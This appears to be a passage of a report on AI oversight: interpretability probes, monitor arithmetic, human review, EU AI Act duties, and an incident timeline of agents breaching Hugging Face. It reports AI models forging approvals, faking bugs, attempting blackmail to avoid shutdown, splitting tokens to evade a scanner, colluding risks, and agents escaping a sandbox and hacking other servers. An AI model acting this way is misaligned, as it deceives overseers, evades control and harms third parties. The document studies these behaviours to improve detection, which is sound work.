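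*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Ordinary probes did badly when the style of the text changed, and seemed to do worse on a larger model. Probes trained on a variety of styles reached an AUC of about 0.98 on new styles, at both model sizes. So some of the fragility comes from narrow training data, which developers can fix. But a new motive would be a much harder test than a new style, because a model that has developed its own reasons for deceiving people may have quite different internal activity from one that is following an instruction to lie.

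### Finding concepts without labels

Researchers would like to identify the concepts in a model without having to specify them in advance. According to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the main obstacle is that models store many more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons help represent a jumble of unrelated concepts. Researchers call this *superposition*.

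A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the jumble. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each a is how strong that pattern is in the current text. The network is trained to rebuild h accurately while keeping almost all the a's at zero. The patterns, called *features*, often match recognisable concepts. A person or another AI system names each one by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitation, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

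In *circuit tracing*, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones for a given prompt, then draw a diagram of the strongest links. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The method explains a single answer in detail, but it is too laborious for monitoring a live system, and somebody still has to interpret the diagram.

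### The words a model could say

The most important recent work is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models. Its main tool, the *Jacobian lens*, turns a list of activations into a ranked list of words. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations in one layer would alter the activations in the last layer, for the current token and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand ordinary prompts:

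J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers. To read a new list of activations, the researchers multiply the list by J and then use the model's output step to turn the result into words. The top words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging removes what is specific to any single prompt.

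In one test, Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the pattern produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is much better evidence than a probe's score because it shows the model was using the concept.

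The patterns the lens can read account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions well, but it could hardly do reasoning that required an unstated intermediate step. Anthropic's summary says Claude lost higher-order cognitive functions, which is a bit too strong, because it held up considerably better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps. Written reasoning and this internal workspace seem to be partial substitutes. If so, reading the workspace might recover some of the reasoning that newer models no longer write out.

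Some processing bypasses the workspace. Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it did so in good Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour the model has practised enough might also bypass the workspace.

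### What audits have found

Anthropic used the lens when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in a piece of software and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model decided this, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. In another test, the model had a subordinate agent approve its action and used the approval as if it came from a person, while the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

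These are real faults in a production model, although they came up in tests. The transcripts also recorded the false bug and the false approval, so the lens mostly added evidence about what the model was representing as it acted, which gave the researchers a stronger reason to think the model was not simply making a mistake.

In another case, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented situation in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its internal activity, which suggested that it had recognised a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns behind these words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model still declined in the large majority of runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on knowing about the test, but the ordinary test had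 made it look safer than it was.

The words "fake" and "fraud" appeared when Opus 4.6 forged an approval, but also when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that some search results were an attempt to manipulate it. An automatic alarm for those words would therefore flag a model for being careful. Before relying on such an alarm, a developer would need to know its recall and false-positive rate, which cannot be calculated from six selected cases.

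Models with planted faults allow a more controlled test. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during earlier training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers, but almost none for a normal model. These words had already appeared after the model read documents about cheating, before the training stage in which it learned to cheat. They may be a useful early warning, or they may partly reflect the documents' subject. The lens showed no such words on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

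A second model had a hidden aim of getting high scores from the programs that grade answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it believed the programs gave such recipes higher scores. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but it never showed either word in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

In both experiments, however, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Amodei describes a fairer trial at Anthropic, in which one team planted a fault and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools help an investigation, but not that they would have been enough on their own.

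### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei wants to turn such methods into the equivalent of a medical scan for AI. His main argument is that deception makes outward behaviour unreliable as evidence. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't want to depend on it. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

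Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind but was writing for himself, replied in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once held a similar view, but came to think that its supporters demand much more of behavioural tests than of interpretability tools, which make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. The hardest problem is ruling out deception. A researcher who finds no sign of it may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

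Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect *most* problems, while Nanda asked whether any method could be highly reliable against a superintelligence, and suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard. A tool could easily meet Amodei's standard and fail Nanda's. Nanda also corrected his post after noticing that Amodei had never called interpretability the only reliable path.

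One commenter under the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where something might be hiding. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain. Nanda added that something could still be hidden in the parts people believe they understand.

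Later work has strengthened Amodei's case on progress. In April 2025 he could point to little practical use, but Anthropic and Google have since built working probes, and Anthropic has used internal readings in a release audit. The results also revealed something that outward behaviour had concealed, as he had hoped. They don't show that the tools reliably detect most problems, which is the goal for 2027. That year is close, and no test has yet counted how many faults auditors miss when they don't know about them in advance.

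Nanda's case for several layers has held up well. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text monitor works because the two make different errors, as he predicted. In his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had given up trying to understand models completely and now favours simpler methods that it can test on current models. He has told 80,000 Hours that he is "a big convert to probes", and his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that he thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

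Nanda thought chain-of-thought monitoring was probably an easier gain than interpretability, but that judgement looks weaker now that chain-of-thought monitoring has lost some of its reliability. This loss makes reading a model's internal activity more valuable, though not more reliable.

### Access to the weights

All these methods require access that ordinary users don't have. Someone who pays to use Claude or Gemini exchanges text with the model, but the activations stay on the company's computers. A probe needs the activations of the model it monitors, so Cunningham and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations to guard it. The Jacobian lens also requires running calculations backwards through the network, which takes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. By default, only the developer of a closed model can do this.

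Outsiders can test the methods on models whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example from the paper on an open model, which helps to show that the technique works but cannot confirm what Anthropic reported about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including two of the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work. These experts can judge the reasoning and interpretation, but they would need access to Claude itself to repeat the measurements.

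The developer also chooses the labels and decides which errors are acceptable. When Kramár and colleagues set the alert threshold for their probes, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times worse than one on a harmless question about computer security. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, so security professionals get many more of the false alarms. The choice may be reasonable, but a customer could not have discovered it, because the probe's score never appears in the conversation.

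## From an alert to a human decision to stop

When a probe gives a case a high score or a second language model flags it, a person still has to review the case, decide whether the alarm is real and, if it is, halt the agent in time. How many cases that person has to review depends mostly on how rare the dangerous ones are.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company runs 10 million trajectories and 10 are dangerous. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true rate.) Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so on average it catches 9.5 of the dangerous trajectories and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alert in a thousand is correct. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a year's full-time work for one person.

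In general,

precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the *base rate*, the share of trajectories that are dangerous. When p is one in a million, better recall hardly improves precision. Even perfect recall would only raise the number of real alerts from 9.5 to 10, and the 10,000 false ones would still be there. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the example.

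A company can also add a second monitor that re-examines only the alerts. This monitor reads about ten thousand cases instead of ten million, so the company can afford a slower and more expensive model. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones:

| | One monitor | With a second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 100 |
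| Share of alerts that are real | about 0.1% | about 8% |
| Review time at ten minutes each | about 1,670 hours | about 18 hours |
| Chance that all ten dangerous cases reach a person | about 60% | about 21% |

The review now takes a little over two working days, and about one alert in 13 is real. However, the second monitor discards about one of the ten dangerous trajectories, which makes it unlikely that all ten reach a person. (The last row assumes that the monitors' success on one case is independent of their success on the others.) Eight or nine examples are enough if the company wants to know whether its model has a habit of cheating, but the loss matters a lot if a single dangerous trajectory could cause a disaster.

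The calculation also assumes that the second monitor clears 99% of the first monitor's false alerts. This is harder than clearing 99% of ordinary traffic, because the false alerts are the harmless cases that looked most suspicious to the first monitor. A similar language model with similar instructions may flag them for the same reasons. If the second monitor also flags half of them, about 5,000 remain, and checking them takes more than 830 hours; if it flags all of them, it saves no work.

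Shared mistakes are more dangerous when they concern real misbehaviour. In this arrangement, the second monitor never checks the trajectories that the first one missed. The company could instead run both monitors on every trajectory and raise an alert if either flags it. If the monitors catch 95% and 90% of dangerous cases and their errors are unrelated, together they would miss only 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10), though they would also raise more false alarms. But if every case that gets past the better monitor also gets past the weaker one, they would miss 5%, the same as the better monitor alone. This overlap is more likely when an agent is trying to avoid detection, because a trick that works on one language model may well work on similar models. This is another reason to pair an activation probe with a text-reading model, as Anthropic does.

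### The time left to act

People can prevent a harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until harm

where the clock starts at the first sign that a monitor could have noticed. The PocketOS deletion left nine seconds, too few for any human review, while the speedrun agent's hour of work on its sandbox left a real chance. A faster monitor shortens only the detection time, so it could not have helped Summer Yue, who lost her time on the way to the computer.

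An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions during a 30-minute review. If it carries on while people deliberate, they may reach a perfectly good decision about a situation that no longer exists. A company can arrange the review in several ways:

| Arrangement | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review after the session | Repeats in later sessions | The harm in this session has already happened |
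| Review during the session, with power to pause it | The steps after the alert | Constant computing, and idle time after false alarms |
| Blocking every action until someone or something clears it | The harmful action itself | A delay at every step |

Blocking is the safest arrangement, but the delays add up quickly. If an automated check takes two seconds, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 20% longer to finish its work. If a person takes a minute to approve each action, half an hour of work takes three and a half hours, and the person will probably soon be approving actions without reading them. Many fast checks can also be a nuisance, because with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action, a task of 1,000 actions has about a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption.

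*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes choosing the form of human oversight by risk. A person would take part in the decisions of higher-risk systems (*human in the loop*) but only supervise low-risk ones, stepping in when something looks wrong (*human on the loop*). The paper acknowledges that human review can delay urgent decisions, for instance in emergency medicine.

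For agents, however, it makes more sense to sort individual actions by risk than whole systems, because the same coding agent may read a harmless file and, ten seconds later, delete a database. The company could require approval for deletions, payments and public posts, and let everything else run under a monitor that can pause the session. If 2 of the 180 actions in half an hour need a minute's approval each, the agent loses two minutes. Such a rule could have saved PocketOS's data, provided it covered the command that deleted the storage volume.

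OpenAI describes an incident in which one of its models got past a security scanner that was looking for an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and joined them only while the program was running, so the complete token never appeared in one piece. A check on each action by itself would not have been enough to catch this. A company also needs a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions.

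Stopping an agent can also do damage. If someone halts it halfway through moving a database, the data may be in a worse state than if the move had finished or never started. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the European law, lists this as a typical fault of stop buttons. It recommends that the builder define a safe state in advance and test the transition to it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

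Few companies have published figures on how many alerts a real monitoring system produces. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that, by March 2026, OpenAI had run for five months on the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, read each session after it ended, including the chain of thought and the tool calls. It assigned a category and severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. An agent could therefore have done damage hours before the system flagged it.

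OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories in this way. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent *scheming*, where a model secretly pursues a plan against its developers' wishes.

The workload at this level of severity was manageable, since a thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor's false-positive rate for such alerts was at most 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the invented example.

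But a monitor that misses most misbehaviour also produces few alerts. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real work. Its best evidence was that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others nobody had reported. This is reassuring, but the cases employees notice are probably the ones that are easy to catch. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI noted that the test was in several ways easier than real monitoring. A better test would be to plant realistic attacks among ordinary sessions, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they stop.

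OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. That could still leave nearly 20,000 of every 20 million trajectories unmonitored. These would not be a random sample, since an unusual setup may also lack other safeguards. The 99.9% figure also applies only to internal coding. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had until then focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. A company can therefore truthfully report almost complete coverage of one activity while leaving much of another unmonitored.

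Even a late review can reveal a cause that developers can fix, as one of the cases the monitor found shows. An agent got the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built up code in small steps so that no single step looked alarming. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Such incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

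*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls this kind of work *systemic oversight*. It means looking for patterns over many tasks and changing the system so that future tasks go better. *Real-time oversight* means correcting or halting a single task before harm occurs. OpenAI's March system did useful systemic oversight but could not do real-time oversight, because it read each session only after it ended.

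#### A model watching its own kind

The obvious objection to this system is that OpenAI was using its newest model to monitor agents built on the same model or its close relatives. Companies monitor their models because they don't fully trust them, but this system depended on trusting one of those models as the monitor. If that model started to scheme, it might recognise agents similar to itself and deliberately not report them.

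OpenAI staff who worked on the system agreed that such collusion was a concern they needed to measure. They said that several monitors, some of them older models, read every trajectory. They still preferred to rely mainly on the most capable model, because the misbehaviour they saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task or seeming to have completed it, which gives an agent no particular reason to protect another.

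This is a good answer for the misbehaviour OpenAI had found. It is weaker for scheming, because the finding that there was none came largely from the monitors whose reliability is in question. Older models provide a real check, but they come from the same company and may share many of the newer model's blind spots. The staff also expected a model planning to fool the monitor to reveal the plan in its chain of thought, which models at the time could hardly control. GPT-6 Astra's results in September make that assumption much harder to rely on.

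### Pausing a model and restoring it

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much broader stop. About two months earlier, it had used the model from the speedrun and scanner incidents to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to the model. When the model did things that no pre-release test had covered, the company withdrew access to the whole model.

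A pause like this removes most of the time pressure, because the model can't do anything new while nobody is running it. Staff can investigate for weeks if they need to. But the pause also stops all the model's useful work, which is a lot to give up when the model can do original mathematics.

Before it restored access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, added the monitor that follows the whole trajectory, and gave users a better view of what their agents had done. The tests seem to have been particularly useful, since OpenAI found that improvements on them carried over to real use. When it published its account, OpenAI had been running the model again for several weeks, with limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. That is a short period, and OpenAI was again relying partly on its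 own monitors to detect any circumvention.

The new monitor keeps the decision time short by leaving the final decision to the user, who knows the task and can often recognise a false alarm in seconds. But the user also wants the work finished, and the alert may concern something they have no authority to permit. When OpenAI replayed old situations, the monitor missed one in which the agent, looking for a missing resource, logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines that belonged to other employees. Even if the monitor had caught this, the user would have been the wrong person to approve it. Alerts that concern other people's systems should go to somebody with authority over those systems.

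By August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had given the most serious decisions to specialist staff. Activation probes now check every token the model writes, and increasingly powerful automated investigators examine whatever the probes flag. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something concerning. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

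This rule is sensible because nobody has to prove that the agent is dangerous while it is still running. An undecided case ends in a pause, and OpenAI mainly loses some computing time. The time limits are less impressive. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in the two half-hours, unless someone pauses it earlier. A team that used the full hour could have been just too late to stop the speedrun post. In practice, staff may well be much faster than the limits require.

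OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the model activity it covers, though this varies widely by task. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. Still, a fifth is a substantial expense, and a company under pressure could save money by monitoring less activity without changing the monitoring system itself.

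### People as overseers

Even a well-timed alert is of little use if the person who opens it misjudges it. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, because pilots and industrial plant operators also have to supervise machines that are usually right.

One of the main problems is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system indicates. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It was very reliable, but not perfect. On the monitoring task, these participants did worse than those without the computer. They missed events when the computer did not point them out (*errors of omission*), and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other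 instruments that were completely reliable (*errors of commission*).

Attention is another weakness. In experiments that began during the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving around a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Supervising a well-behaved AI agent is similar, because almost nothing happens for a very long time.

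In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use for decisions. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. Training and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably solve the problem. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because the promise of a human check makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them.

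Green draws on an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. Organisations often automate a decision because the machine makes it better or faster than a person could, then ask a person to check whether the machine's decisions are acceptable. By their own reasoning, that person is the poorer judge. Bainbridge called this checking an "impossible task". The problem gets worse as the machine improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people trust an accurate system more and are then less likely to notice when it fails.

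Most of this evidence comes from people who have to accept or reject a machine's recommendation. Reviewing AI alerts is somewhat different, because the monitor has already selected the suspicious cases and the reviewer does not have to watch uneventful traffic for hours. Judging whether an agent had permission to post something can also be much easier than doing the agent's work. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies less to obvious rule-breaking than to cases like Astra's underperformance on safety research, where the reviewer has to know what good work would have looked like.

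But the selection also creates problems. A reviewer who has just dismissed twelve false alerts is likely to expect the thirteenth to be false too. If the monitor supplies a confident summary, the reviewer may simply adopt it, including any errors. Time pressure adds to these problems. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. In the invented example, 8.6 real alerts reached a person. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one in five of these, they would recognise only about 6.8 of the ten dangerous trajectories, even though the first monitor had a recall of 95%.

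Companies can measure this loss by planting test cases among the real alerts. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans, which also gives screeners something to find. A company that publishes only its monitor's recall leaves out the performance of its human reviewers, who may be the weakest part of the process.

Green proposes that an institution that wants to use an algorithm for a decision should first have to justify using one at all, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the institution could go ahead. He designed this for government agencies, and a private company has no comparable democratic procedure. But demanding evidence makes sense for AI companies too, because a company can easily claim that "a human reviews serious cases" and the claim is hard to check.

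Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Giving people responsibility without these creates an illusion of control. It can also create what Kandikatla and Radeljić, using an established term, call a *moral crumple zone*, in which the overseer takes the blame for the machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The reviewer who had ten minutes for an alert may be held responsible for a decision they had no realistic chance to control.

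### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. AI built into certain products that EU safety law regulates can also count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make it capable of logging events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and follow how the system is working. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, the *deployer*, to monitor its operation and keep the logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. Article 12 does not specifically mention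 a model's chain of thought or its activations, so a company might comply with it without recording the material on which the best monitors depend.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do and can monitor it for unexpected behaviour, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override or ignore that output, and interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

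The law names automation bias but requires only that the provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. If Green is right about training, awareness will not help much. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Adding a second person has the same weakness as adding a second monitor, because two people who see the same high-confidence match on the same screen may well make the same mistake.

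Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies think an organisational chart proves this. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. None of these articles sets a maximum time between an alert and a stop, so a deployer could have a well-trained overseer and a working stop button and still act too slowly for the system it runs.

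These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

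The postponement makes little difference to the agents discussed here, because most of them probably fall outside these articles. The Act defines high risk by what a system is for, and ordinary software development is not one of the listed purposes. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Articles 12, 14 and 26 would therefore probably not have required anyone at OpenAI to watch when the speedrun agent left its sandbox, though the European Commission has separate powers over companies that provide general-purpose models.

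## What the incidents and investigations of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. None of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered the test. In August the company published a technical report with a timeline, much of it accurate to the minute. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a second report based on the agents' own records. With both reports, readers can examine date by date what the agents had done, who at OpenAI knew, and why nobody stopped them.

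The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They had to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on the sandbox to contain them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

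Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent that rarely gives up and has a large budget will try many other approaches when it cannot succeed honestly.

### Who knew what, and when

The trouble started in training on 12 May, two months before the attack. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory, the internal store from which agents fetch software packages, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate at all. Its timeline first records a person seeing the board two weeks later.

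By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet from environments where this was not permitted. Around the same time, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. These observations covered most of what a responder needed to know, more than six weeks before the attack. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed. OpenAI is reviewing why and accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

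On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so staff who had traced a hacking alert to a hacking test may have thought that explained it. But the agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and they kept them until 5 July. The monitoring worked, because the alert was real and people correctly identified its source, but the decision that followed was wrong.

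**5 July.** The next alert came after the agents' traffic had knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a complete takeover. They took Artifactory offline the same day, and by the end of 6 July they had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

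This was a quick and competent response to a software flaw. But the agents had spent weeks finding flaws, and the restart left them free to find another. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not see the significance of the agents' communication, though its on-call staff had connected the agents to the board eight days before. The rebuild wiped the board, but only as a side effect.

**8 to 13 July.** Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board that afternoon. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins that somebody had exposed online and shared them with the others. On 11 July, the agents extracted credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single server process to having administrator-level access across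 several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack, because nobody there knew about it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI ran monitors on much of its training and coding work, but not on these tests.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

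Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and took control of a machine that the research system ran on.

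On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The alert that led to this discovery concerned OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned what they had done until Hugging Face worked it out.

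### How long it took to notice

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's 30 July disclosure about misconfigured tests going back to April.

OpenAI detected a later case much faster. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September.

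The table gives the detection lag for each case. Where a company gave only its disclosure date, the lag is an upper limit.

| What the agents did | When | Who noticed | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the first note for other agents | 12 May | One OpenAI team, around 26 May | About two weeks |
| Reached the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | The same team, in late May | A few days at most |
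| Took administrator rights over Artifactory | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | Nine days |
| Reached the internet again after the rebuild | 8 July | OpenAI's responders, 19–20 July | About 12 days |
| Ran a first command at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Under two and a half days |
| The same command at Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Nine days |
| Breached three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Up to about four months |
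| Contacted an outside chatbot from a training run | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Five days at most |

The two Hugging Face rows concern the same act, which the victim noticed about a week before the operator did. The activity stood out more at Hugging Face because a stranger running commands on its servers is suspicious whatever the commands are. At OpenAI, it came from a hacking test that the company had approved. Signs of an attack are therefore least informative to an operator in the tests where its models are most dangerous. OpenAI could have looked instead for contact with anything outside the test, which no ExploitGym task permitted.

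The September case reflects best on OpenAI, which stopped the run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. But the agent had already reached the chatbot, so stopping the run could only prevent further actions. One case is also not enough to show that detection has become faster in general.

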